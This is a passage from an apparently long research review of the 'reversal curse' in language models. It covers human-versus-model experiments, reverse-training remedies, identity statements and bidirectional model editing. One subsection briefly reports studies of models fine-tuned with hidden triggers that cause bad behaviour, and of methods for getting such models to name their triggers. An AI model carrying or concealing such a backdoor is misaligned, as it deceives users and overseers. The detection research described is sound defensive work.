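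The training data differed too. In the 24-layer experiment, each test entity appeared in only one sentence, so John was never a cue. Wang and Sun used six pairs of relations and chose the order of each fact at random, so most of their test entities must have been a cue in some facts and an answer in others. Their data also included thousands of entities to learn the rule from, compared with 140 pairs in the 24-layer experiment.

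### Is it the order or the relation?

In Zhu, Liu and colleagues' experiments on invented families, models that had learned that "son" is the inverse of "father" still failed when a question reversed the order of the names. The researchers also tested symmetric relations such as friendship, which need no inverse because the same word applies in both directions. Models trained on "A is the friend of B" still did far worse when the question named B than when it named A, and the gap was about as large as for fathers and sons.

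With enough training data, the models learned the rule in a general form. After training on 2,000 invented families, they almost never correctly completed an inverse statement about new people described in the prompt, but after training on 10,000, they did so 95% of the time. Learning the rule still didn't let them recall a stored name in the untrained order. Forward and reversed questions were about equally easy for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

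This is good evidence that word order causes the failure, although the study used few relations and templated sentences. It doesn't show why order matters so much. A reversed question gives the model B as a cue and requires it to produce A. This is hard if the B-to-A weights are untrained, or if the model has separate representations of B as a cue and as an answer. Each name in this study had three tokens drawn from small pools, so entanglement could also have contributed.

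### What would separate the explanations

The 24-layer experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues would be a good starting point, because its names are single tokens and it failed anyway. A researcher could make three changes to it, one at a time:

1. Raise the number of pairs that appear in both orders from 140 to many thousands. If reversal emerges, the theory describes models with too little evidence for the rule.
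2. Add unrelated facts in which the test entities serve as cues, such as where John lives. If this is enough, the problem is that John's row was never trained at all, and a model might need only some experience of John as a cue, not the reversed fact itself.
3. Once reversal works, replace the single tokens with longer names, some sharing tokens and some not. Failure only for names that share tokens would point to entanglement. Failure for all longer names would point to inconsistency, or to some other difficulty with names of several tokens.

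A researcher could also compare a model's internal state when it reads "Bob" with its state when it is about to produce "Bob". If Wang and Sun are right about inconsistency, models should be better at reversal when these two states are more alike.

The two explanations are largely compatible, but they suggest different remedies. The objective explains why the backward link gets no direct training, and the binding diagnosis may explain why the link doesn't develop indirectly. If the missing training is the whole problem, developers have to supply the reversed facts in some form. If the problem is representation, a better architecture could make next-token prediction sufficient.

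### Models that read backward

This explanation applies equally to text read from right to left. If the direction of training is what matters, a model trained on reversed text should learn about as well, but have trouble recalling facts in forward order instead of backward order.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained models of three sizes on 20 years of neuroscience papers, either in normal order or reversed character by character. The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In each of 200 test items, the model had to pick the real abstract over a version with altered results. The backward models did slightly better than the forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest models in both groups beat human neuroscientists.

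The comparison used only three models in each direction, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The backward models were also significantly worse at predicting their text. Item difficulty for the forward models matched item difficulty for the experts only weakly, and the match was even weaker for the backward models.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, found almost identical loss for normal and reversed text when they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, in English and in other languages. A model already trained on normal text had higher loss on reversed text, and further training didn't fully close the gap, so the preference for one direction came from the earlier training.

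Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, offers a proof that next-token loss is the same for a body of text and its reversal, apart from relabelling. But the proof also reverses the direction in which the model reads, so it shows only that reading reversed text backward is the same problem as reading the original forward. Still, a perfect model would have the same total loss in either direction, because the probabilities it gives each token multiply to the same probability for the whole text.

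Real models are not perfect, and normal text seems to be somewhat easier to predict forward. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, along with matching forward models. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. At the larger size, they came close to the forward model on some tests but fell well behind on others:

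| Test | Forward model | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 67.1% | 62.4% |
| Trivia questions | 57.3% | 39.1% |
| School mathematics | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| Writing code | 13.4% | 1.2% |

Given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", the backward model supplied "J.K. Rowling". This is what its training rewarded, since it learned to predict each token from those after it, though Yin and colleagues describe the result as resolving the reversal curse. The model should have trouble going from the author to the book if its training text always put the author first. This example can't test that, because Rowling and Harry Potter appear together in both orders. A cleaner test would train forward and backward models on the same invented facts, always with the name first. The forward model should be able to go only from the name to the description, and the backward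 model only from the description to the name.

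## What happens when people and language models learn the same facts?

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared people and fine-tuned language models after both had learned the same eight sentences. People could usually judge the sentences correctly when the names were swapped, while the models did no better than guessing. Most earlier research on backward recall had tested either people or models, with different material and questions, so a gap between them could have come from the tests.

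### A ranking of five chess players

Han and McClelland invented a ranking of chess ability for Einstein, Elvis Presley and Presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. Suppose it runs, from best to worst, Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners saw only sentences comparing neighbours in the ranking, and each pair always appeared in the same order. For example, they had to learn that "Lincoln is better than Einstein" is true and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" is false, but no training sentence named Einstein before Lincoln.

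The four neighbouring pairs gave eight sentences. The test had 40 sentences, covering every pair in both orders. The order of names alternated along the ranking, so a learner might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Kennedy is worse than Einstein". To conclude that Lincoln is better than Kennedy, the learner has to reverse one of the sentences.

The presidents always came first, third and fifth. In half of the 12 possible rankings, Einstein was second and Presley fourth, as most people would expect. In the other half, they swapped places.

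Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online who knew who all five figures were. The participants went through the eight sentences 20 times, answering true or false and then seeing the right answer, with arithmetic questions in between. After a longer break of arithmetic, they took the 40-sentence test twice without feedback. The results include only the 54 people who got at least 80% right in the last four rounds of training.

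Han and McClelland fine-tuned three models with public weights, DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained each model five times per ranking, with 75 passes through the sentences each time.

### What people and models could work out

People took about ten rounds to pass 90% accuracy on the training sentences, and the fine-tuned models took 35. We can conclude little from this difference, because a model's learning speed depends on settings such as the size of each training step. By the end, the models got every training sentence right and people got about 97%, but people did much better on the test.

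| | Expected ranking | Unexpected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

People did well on every kind of sentence. The models got the training sentences right but were at chance on reversed ones. They did better when comparing people further apart in the ranking, and best when comparing the top player with the bottom one. This is odd because all of those comparisons require a reversal.

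Han and McClelland suspect that the top and bottom players are easier to learn. A crude rule based on this idea can reproduce the whole pattern. In the example, training sentences that start with Lincoln always make him the better player, and those that start with Roosevelt always make him the worse one. Kennedy is the better player in some sentences that start with his name and the worse one in others, and no sentences start with Einstein or Presley. Under the rule, a model memorises the eight training sentences and judges new ones only by the name that comes first, guessing unless that name is Lincoln or Roosevelt.

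| Kind of sentence | Number in the test | Expected score under the rule | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 8 | 100% | at ceiling |
| Reversed | 8 | 50% | at chance |
| One player in between | 12 | 67% | intermediate |
| Two players in between | 8 | 75% | intermediate |
| Three players in between | 4 | 100% | notably higher |

The rule scores 75% overall, and the models averaged about 76%. A model that also assumed that Einstein beats Presley would score 80% on the expected rankings and 70% on the others, which is also close to the models' actual scores. The match shows that these scores are no evidence that the models combined sentences, though it doesn't prove that they used such a rule.

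Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than people, which is doubtful for fine-tuning. The unexpected rankings lowered people's scores by 4.6 points and the models' by 5.8, and the drop was statistically significant only for the models, which had many more runs. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 99 people reasoned significantly less accurately from statements about animals' weights when the statements contradicted what they knew.

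### Two ways people did it

After the test, Han and McClelland asked people to write down the ranking and say how much they had kept it in mind. They classed those who answered "quite a bit" or "a great deal" as rankers, who had apparently combined the sentences into a single list. The others seem to have remembered the sentences separately and recalled the ones they needed.

Rankers were about 10 percentage points more accurate than non-rankers, with the clearest advantage when one or two players ranked between the pair being compared. They also took about the same time on every kind of sentence, as if they were reading each answer off the list. Non-rankers took longer on reversed sentences than on learned ones. Someone who reads "Einstein is worse than Lincoln" and remembers only "Lincoln is better than Einstein" has to find the stored sentence and then take the extra step of turning it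 around. Non-rankers could usually do this, so people don't need to build a ranking to reverse a fact.

The evidence about strategies comes from what people said afterwards. People who are good at the task may also be more likely to build a ranking, so the ranking may not have caused their higher scores. Han and McClelland describe the rankers as proactive learners, but only 29 of the 54 reported having the ranking in mind during training, compared with 37 during the test. At least eight people therefore changed strategy when they were asked about distant players.

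Russin and colleagues found the same contrast in response times, without relying on self-reports. They taught 40 people an order of seven pictures. When people later compared those pictures from memory, they were more accurate and no slower when the pictures were further apart in the order. When they had to work out an order of new pictures from clues on the screen, they were slower and less accurate when the pictures were further apart. So the same person can use either method, depending on whether the order is familiar.

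Language models showed a similar contrast. On rankings they knew from their original training, such as countries by population, they were generally more accurate for items further apart. On invented rankings in the prompt, accuracy fell with distance in 15 of 18 models. Models can therefore hold a usable ranking in their weights, at least for facts that appear in a great deal of text, but Han and McClelland's models failed to build one from eight sentences.

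### The same facts in the prompt

Han and McClelland also gave the models the training sentences in context, with the correct answers. The models scored above 90% on those sentences within two rounds. They did better on the test than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people. When they compared players with one or two others ranked between them, their scores depended heavily on whether the ranking matched expectations, even when they reasoned before answering.

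Llama 3.1 70B did much better when the information was easier to use. It answered almost perfectly when given the finished ranking as a single line, and about as well as people when given only the sentences needed for each question. It used a roughly constant amount of reasoning when it had the list, as the rankers did, but needed more for distant comparisons when it had separate sentences, as did people working from clues. The model could therefore draw the inferences once the relevant sentences had been chosen for it, though that removed part of the task.

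Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and context more fully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked the same questions. One test used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Given a description, the model had to assign the right name the highest probability among four options. It was nearly always right with the facts in context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on sentences with the name first.

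A score near zero is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been answers in training, whatever the description. The training data included other celebrities in both orders, so their names had been answers, but the tested names had not. The score therefore exaggerates the weakness of the backward link. Asch and Ebenholtz gave a similar explanation for poor backward recall in people.

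Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, in which a "grud", for example, was a type of "abme". After fine-tuning, the model answered reversed questions about the hierarchy above chance, though less accurately than when it had the documents in context. It may have inferred the answers from other facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings, as other birds do, can link eagles to birds without reversing the sentence "birds include eagles".

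Learning from context has limits too. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model's in-context score on reversals dropped sharply. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some kinds of question when it was given the facts in context than when it was fine-tuned on them.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) even found the opposite advantage in very small models. Models that learned a fixed ranking of seven images in their weights, seeing only neighbouring pairs, could also compare images further apart. Models that had to read a new ranking from context each time learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. On pairs missing from the context, they beat chance only when one image was at the top or bottom of the ranking. Whether context helps a model depends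 on how its earlier training taught it to use context.

### Bringing the original text back

If a model can reverse a sentence it is reading but not one it has learned, one remedy is to store the sentence and show it to the model again when a question is asked. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The title comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but went straight to them when they later needed them. The rats had learned something they had no use for at the time, and a backward link is similar because the forward task doesn't require it.

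In one test, the researchers trained small models from scratch on 20,000 invented facts and on the reversals of all but 200. Some training documents also contained both versions of a fact, which taught the models to reverse a fact in context. Without retrieval, the models scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, although they had learned the forward versions. Other models did very well when they received a few earlier documents with each question, including at least one relevant document. Retrieving irrelevant documents didn't help much, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

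Retrieval also depended on the models' skill at using context. When the researchers removed the documents that contained both versions of a fact, accuracy on the missing reversals reached only about 12%, even when the right document was in the context. Large commercial models have learned this skill from ordinary text, so the limit probably matters less for them.

The experiment also skipped the hardest part of a real system's task, finding the relevant documents, because the researchers chose them. Finding them may be fairly easy for a simple reversal, since a word search for either "stork" or "baby" will turn up a document that names both, whichever word comes first in the document. It is harder when a common name appears in thousands of documents, or when the question shares no words with the text.

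Stored documents resemble episodic memory in people, and Lampinen and colleagues connect the result to complementary learning systems theory. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences, while the cortex slowly learns general knowledge from many of them. People are usually thought to need both because new memories would otherwise overwrite old ones. Lampinen and colleagues add that a record of the original experience can later be used in ways nobody anticipated.

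This may be partly why people recall pairs in both directions. Someone who remembers studying stork and baby together can recall either word from that memory. Han and McClelland's non-rankers also seem to have worked like a retrieval system, finding the relevant sentences and reasoning from them. The rankers did something closer to adding a model's own inferences to its training data. But the theory doesn't predict how strong the backward link should be. The evidence that latent learning depends on the hippocampus is also mixed, since damage to it impairs latent learning in some studies but not others.

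### How fair was the comparison?

Judging a sentence true or false is easier than recalling a name, and a guess is right half the time. People's scores of 86% to 90% therefore can't be compared with the roughly 57% that Kahana found for recall of word pairs. Han and McClelland's results are about using a fact with its terms reversed, not about producing A from B.

Every question contained both names, which should have helped the models too. Lin and colleagues found that models often picked a name from a list when they couldn't produce it. Han and McClelland's models may have stayed at chance because eight fixed sentences with one-word answers are easy to memorise word for word. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each fact in 30 wordings, and still found no backward recall.

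People also had time to think, and may have silently rehearsed the pairs in both orders, while the fine-tuned models had to answer at once. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) examined how much thinking time helps by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts and then training it to reason about what it had learned. The model became about as good at combining two stored facts as it was with all the facts in context. It improved on pure reversals but remained far behind its in-context performance. It usually attempted reversals by recalling one invented celebrity after another and checking whether the description fitted. This method uses only the forward link, from name to description, and fails if the model never recalls the right name.

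The fine-tuning method probably matters more for multi-step comparisons than for reversals. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on neighbouring pairs from rankings of nine items, such as invented sports teams. The models correctly compared items further apart, though LoRA generally did worse than updating all the weights or only the final layer. But the training data gave each pair in both orders, so the models never had to reverse anything. Han and McClelland's models may have failed at multi-step comparisons because they were trained with LoRA, because they saw each pair in only one order, or both.

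Han and McClelland also excluded the quarter of participants who didn't learn the sentences well enough, which probably raised the human average. Their models are weak by 2026 standards. The scores for facts given in context are the most likely to be out of date, since Llama 3.1 70B was already close to perfect with a finished ranking.

The failure on reversed facts is the best-supported result. It also appears in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, and in Gemma 3 4B, which Coda-Forno and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on invented facts. Gemma scored near zero on reversals missing from its training data, even though that data gave many other facts in both orders. Several of these studies share researchers, but Berglund and colleagues found the same failure independently.

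Chaudhry and colleagues also gave their model practice at producing every name it would need, by including training prompts that asked for a random name from the list. When the model had to answer without reasoning, it still couldn't find the right name from a description, even in 16 attempts. In people, equal practice at producing both words removes much of the backward deficit. Practice at producing the names made no visible difference in the model, which suggests that it lacked the link from the description to the name.

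## Which training data let a model answer in the reverse order?

A model can usually answer a reversed question if its training text also states the fact in that order. A program can create this extra text by reordering the original sentences, or a language model can do so by restating them. One method adds no reversed facts, but a small model trained with it answered only about half of the reversed questions.

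### Stating each fact twice

The simplest method, reverse augmentation, adds a second sentence that states each fact in the opposite order. For example, a developer adds "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" to training data that contains "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*". The model then has to predict the name after reading the description, as the reversed question requires. This worked for the facts about people's jobs in experiments by Zhu, Liu and colleagues.

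To produce a name from a description, a model needs training text in which the name comes after the description, not just text that includes the name somewhere. Practice at producing the names alone didn't help Chaudhry and colleagues' model.

Training a model on some facts in reverse order doesn't help it reverse the others. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, made up pairs of code names and trained a model on every pair forward and on half of them backward as well. The model got no backward questions right about the other half. So a company that wants backward answers about 10,000 products probably has to restate all 10,000 facts in reverse.

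*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* objects that a model trained this way memorises more sentences without getting better at reasoning. That seems right, but it matters mostly when developers can't easily predict which facts people will ask about, because someone has to anticipate each question.

### Reversing the words

Golovneva and colleagues avoided writing new sentences by reversing the old ones mechanically. They trained models on the original text mixed with a reversed copy, using several kinds of reversal:

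| Method | "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" becomes |
|---|---|
| Reverse every word | Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne |
| Keep names whole | A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington |
| Reverse chunks of random length | Through Time / directed A Journey / Daphne Barrington |

The second row assumes the program recognises the film title as a name. A fourth method reverses tokens instead of words and has much the same weakness as the first.

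Golovneva and colleagues compare reversed text to a second language, which a model can tell from ordinary English by its syntax. This is easy in a long passage, but a short reversed sentence can be grammatical but false, as in the second row of the table. The full stop at the front of a reversed sentence gives the model a clue, and developers can also put explicit markers around reversed text.

The code-name test shows why the names must stay whole. The table gives the accuracy on backward questions that were not in the training data.

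| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random chunks of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random chunks of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model trained on reversed words learns to produce "Barrington Daphne" and must then turn this into "Daphne Barrington" to answer a question in normal English. It can apparently learn to do this for two words but not for five. Reversing the order of random chunks works as long as the chunks are sometimes long enough to contain the whole name.

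#### The cue has to match the question

Golovneva and colleagues repeated the test on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which always began with the person's name. When a question gave all six details, a model trained with names kept whole produced the full name 99% of the time, compared with 0% after ordinary training. When the question gave only the birth date, accuracy was still 0%.

In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to produce it from the details together and not from any one of them. Some people may have shared a birth date, but that could hardly explain an accuracy of zero. A developer who expects questions that give only one detail should include training sentences that go directly from that detail to the name.

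The same model could name people in full but got only 0.3% right when asked for the last name alone. It had learned to write "Daphne" before "Barrington" and could not start with the last name. Training with the words reversed gave the opposite results, 99.3% for last names and 0% for full names.

#### What it costs

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about invented celebrities. Both columns show accuracy on questions that reverse the order of the training text.

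| Fine-tuning | Description given, name wanted | Name given, description wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0% | 4% |
| Names kept whole | 89.7% | 6% |
| Random chunks of up to 25 tokens | 99% | 70% |

Keeping names whole doesn't help when the answer is a description, because the program still reverses the words in the description. Accuracy on forward questions hardly changed.

The drawback is clearer when a model learns from reversed text throughout pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on either two trillion tokens of normal text or one trillion tokens in both directions, which takes the same amount of computing. Given a parent's name and ten tries, the ordinary model named the celebrity child 3.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model did so 10.4% of the time, which is still poor, though the models were small. On nine standard tests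 unrelated to reversal, that model averaged 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary one.

A model trained on the one trillion tokens in forward order only averaged 47.5%, so adding the reversed copy did no harm when new text was unavailable. But if a developer has more good text, training on half as much of it seems a lot to give up for a modest gain in backward recall.

### Cutting sentences by meaning

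Cutting sentences into chunks at random often splits a phrase in an awkward place. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, used a second language model to cut each sentence into names and phrases. On each pass through the data, the model being trained was given a sentence in its original order, with the chunks reversed, or with the chunks shuffled, each a third of the time. Markers showed when the order had changed. The number of training sentences stayed the same, so the main extra computation was running the second model.

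In a test on 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on sentences like "A's father is B" correctly answered between 2% and 10% of questions that put the parent first. Simply reversing the order of the tokens raised this only to between 6% and 12%. The new training recipe raised it to about 95%, while accuracy on questions in the original order stayed about the same.

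However, forward recall sometimes got worse. Forward accuracy fell by about 8 points after training on sentences that put the parent first. On a set of questions and answers, it fell from 100% to 90%, while reversed accuracy rose from 3% to 87%.

Cutting chunks by meaning matters most for long answers. When trained by the same recipe with chunks of exactly five words, the model found people's names from their descriptions 97% of the time, slightly more often than with chunks cut by meaning. But on the questions and answers, reversed accuracy was 52% with five-word chunks and 87% with chunks cut by meaning.

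In *Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs*, Lu and colleagues (2024) started from how people reverse knowledge and designed training data that covers both the relation between two names and their order. The order probably matters more, since Guo and colleagues found that changing the order of the names in a question made a very large difference, while changing the relation word usually made little. Text about relations may still help when a model doesn't know the inverse of a relation. *DiffER* lists missing relations, along with split names and lopsided data, among the reasons that even models trained to fill in masked text can fail on reversals.

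### Letting a model write the restatements

Models can reverse a sentence they are reading, so Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to list everything that follows from each training sentence. They then fine-tuned on both its answers and the original text. The instructions gave examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".

A second version gave the model all the training documents at once and asked what followed from one of them in light of the others. This can connect facts from different documents, but the amount of computation grows quickly. For 2,200 documents, the model would have to read the whole collection 2,200 times, or 4.84 million documents in all, unless the developer can reuse some of the computation.

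After fine-tuning on data that included the added inferences, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities almost perfectly, about as well as when it had every fact in its context. On the larger hierarchy of made-up categories, fine-tuning with the added inferences often worked better than putting the facts in context. It also improved answers to reworded forward questions. But questions about categories that the training text mentioned only once remained difficult.

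Splitting the documents into single sentences made the added inferences more useful. If a document states a fact and then restates it, the model can predict the restatement from the preceding text, so training changes the weights little. When the restatement stands alone, the model has to predict it from what its weights already store. Without added inferences, splitting sometimes made results worse.

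This method handles wording better than mechanical reversal does, because the model can change "is a type of" to "include". But the model can also draw false inferences, which fine-tuning would then teach as facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash, on invented material with a clear logical structure. Real documents are messier, so developers should check a sample of the inferences before using them.

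### Statements that add no facts

Ma and colleagues tried to teach models to answer in the reverse order by adding identity statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. They proved that when the training data includes an identity statement for every person, the same one-layer transformer that can't learn reversals from forward facts alone scores the right answer to each reversed question higher than any wrong one.

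The table is a simplified version for one couple, with 1 for each link that the training text requires:

| | Cue is Alice | Cue is Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is Alice** | 1 | ? |
| **Answer is Bob** | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact, that Alice's husband is Bob, requires the 1 in the lower left. The two identity statements require the other two 1s, and the question mark is the backward link. As with forward facts alone, training tends toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit. For a two-by-two matrix, the square of this norm is the sum of the squared cells plus twice the absolute difference between the two diagonal products.

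If the missing cell is 0, this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and the norm is about 2.24. If the missing cell is 1, it gives 4 + 0 = 4, and the norm is 2. Filling in the backward link therefore lowers the norm. Without the identity statements, only the lower-left cell has to be 1. The smallest solution then leaves the other cells at 0 and has a norm of 1, and adding the backward link would raise the norm to 2.

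The completed table has the same form as the autoassociative memory for a pair, *aa*′ + *ab*′ + *ba*′ + *bb*′. The terms *aa*′ and *bb*′ come from the identity statements, *ba*′ comes from the forward fact, and *ab*′ comes from the preference for small solutions.

An autoassociative memory always stores the backward link, but in the transformer the link depends on which solution training reaches, and on the proof's assumptions that every name has its own vector and that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband".

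#### A test in a real model

These conditions matter in practice. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on forward facts and plain identity statements, it did not learn to reverse the facts. They got better results by rewriting the statements for each of 100 randomly matched couples:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", once.
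- "The name of Bob is Bob", once.

None of these sentences puts Bob before Alice. The model learns that "Alice's husband" is named Bob and has a wife named Alice, and that "Bob" is named Bob. When asked for Bob's wife, it can answer "Alice" by treating Bob like Alice's husband, because they share a name.

Accuracy on the reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50% for both spouse and parent-child relationships, compared with about 1% for guessing. The main obstacle was that the model took the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife is Bob. The result also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Average accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

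For a developer, stating each fact in both orders is simpler and works better. It takes two sentences per couple instead of eight, and it doesn't depend on names being short. Ma and colleagues' result matters more as evidence about what causes the reversal curse.

### Facts that should not be reversed

Reversing the order of a sentence can make it false, as when "every dog is a mammal" becomes "every mammal is a dog". A safe reversal changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

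| Original | Safe reversal | False or unsupported reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Every dog is a mammal. | Mammals include dogs. | Every mammal is a dog. |
| Lincoln is better than Einstein. | Einstein is worse than Lincoln. | Einstein is better than Lincoln. |
| Kafka wrote *The Trial*. | *The Trial* is by Kafka. | *The Trial* is Kafka's only book. |
| Ann is Lee's child. | Lee is Ann's parent. | Lee is Ann's father. |

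The case in the last row occurs in practice. Guo and colleagues trained a model on sentences like "A is B's child" and then asked who A's father or mother was. Accuracy was between 63% and 79%, compared with almost 99% for questions that used the word "child", although the order of the names was the same. The training sentence doesn't indicate whether B is A's mother or father, so reversing it couldn't supply that information.

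Some facts have one answer in one direction and many in the other. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sorts relations by how many items can appear on each side. *The Trial* has one author, but "Kafka wrote" can continue with *The Trial*, *The Metamorphosis* or *The Castle*. If the training text mentions the three equally often, a model that predicts it perfectly will give each a probability of one third. A test that accepts only *The Trial* would then mark a correct model wrong two-thirds of the time.

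Some questions have more than one correct answer, such as which novel Kafka wrote. Xu and colleagues therefore tested such relations with yes-or-no questions. In training data, a developer can write "One of Kafka's novels is *The Trial*" or list all the books together. Questions about people have the same problem. A model asked "Who is Joe Biden?" could reply that he is an elderly man, which is true but not the answer being tested.

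Reversing the order of words in a text avoids some of these problems, because reversed text marked as such isn't an ordinary claim. A model can learn that "dog" often precedes "mammal" without reading that all mammals are dogs. But the model still has to work out the right inverse when someone asks a question in normal English.

### Naming the trigger of a trained behaviour

Reversed examples can also help a model report on its own behaviour. Someone might train a model, by accident or on purpose, to behave badly only when a certain word appears in the prompt. The word comes before the behaviour in the training examples, so asking the model what triggers the behaviour is a backward question.

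Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found that models couldn't answer such questions after ordinary fine-tuning. According to Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, adding reversed copies of the examples, with the response before the prompt, solved this for larger models such as GPT-4o. A developer can reverse a whole set of fine-tuning examples without knowing which are harmful, so the method might help find hidden triggers.

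Shen and colleagues found almost no benefit in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores for naming the trigger rose from 0 to 0.02 in one and 0.042 in the other, even counting only the best of 200 guesses. Model size may explain the difference from Betley and colleagues' results, but Shen and colleagues also used more complex behaviours and a stricter measure. They required the trigger itself, while Betley and colleagues had models write a whole prompt and checked whether it contained the trigger.

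Shen and colleagues then rewarded the models for proposing triggers that worked when tested, and the models became much better at naming the real trigger. This training gets around the missing backward link by checking each guess in the forward direction, as models seem to do with multiple-choice questions.

### Edits that work in only one direction

Model editing changes a particular fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Xu and colleagues tested whether such edits also change the answer to the reversed question. For example, they edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. The changes were invented, so the model could not have learned the new answers before.

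One of the best methods for editing facts in a model's weights, applied to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, produced the new answer to 98.45% of forward questions but only 0.88% of reversed ones. Its accuracy on reversed yes-or-no questions was 30%. Putting the edit and some worked examples in the prompt, instead of changing the weights, raised accuracy on open reversed questions to about 52%. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave its original answer.

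Passing this test is harder than learning a new fact, because Xu and colleagues included only cases in which the model already had another answer to the reversed question. The new link from England to Paris has to become stronger than the old one to London. But this competition can't be the whole explanation, because most edits did not make the new answer any more probable.

An obvious remedy is to edit the reversed statement as well. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for models trained to fill in masked text. It builds each edit from both sides of the statement. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing a fact can also update the reversed fact, without a separate edit, if the model has first learned a large set of related facts. In such a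 model, a relation acts roughly like a matrix that connects two entities and can be used in either direction. The result comes from a dataset of neatly organised relations, and it is unclear how far it extends to ordinary text.

### Rules for writing training data

Some training practices have much stronger evidence than others. In the table, "strong" means several research groups found the same thing with different models, and "moderate" means good results from one group or one family of models. "Weak" means the result is promising but depends on narrow conditions.

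| Rule | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| State every important fact in both orders, and don't expect a sample to teach the rest. | Models fail on facts left in one order, in experiments by Berglund, Golovneva, Coda-Forno and their colleagues. | Strong |
| Keep names and phrases whole when reordering text. | Golovneva and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both found that reversing single words or tokens mostly fails. | Strong |
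| Include sentences that lead to the name from each detail people will ask about. | Accuracy was 0% from a birth date alone, in two versions of one biography dataset. | Moderate |
| Have a model write the restatements, put them in separate training examples, and check them. | Lampinen and colleagues got almost perfect reversals, but only with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The need for checking follows from logic, not from an experiment. | Moderate |
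| After editing a fact, test the reversed question and edit that too if necessary. | Xu and colleagues found the failure with nearly every editing method. The remedy has less evidence than the problem. | Strong for testing, moderate for the second edit |
| Use identity statements only where reversed facts are unavailable. | Ma and colleagues reached about 50% in one small model, and much less with long names. | Weak |

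## Do other training methods create one two-way memory or two one-way memories?

Training models to fill a gap using the words on both sides lets them answer many reversed questions that next-token models get wrong. But in most models researchers have examined, the two directions still behave like separate memories. The clearest exceptions are small models trained on invented facts, in which a change to one direction of a fact can carry over to the other.

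### Learning to fill in blanks

Masked training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the rest. Google's BERT models learned this way, with about 15% of the tokens hidden at a time. From "Daphne Barrington directed ____", a model learns to produce the film title, and from "____ directed *A Journey Through Time*", it learns to produce the name. The model can therefore practice both directions on a single sentence without any change to its word order.

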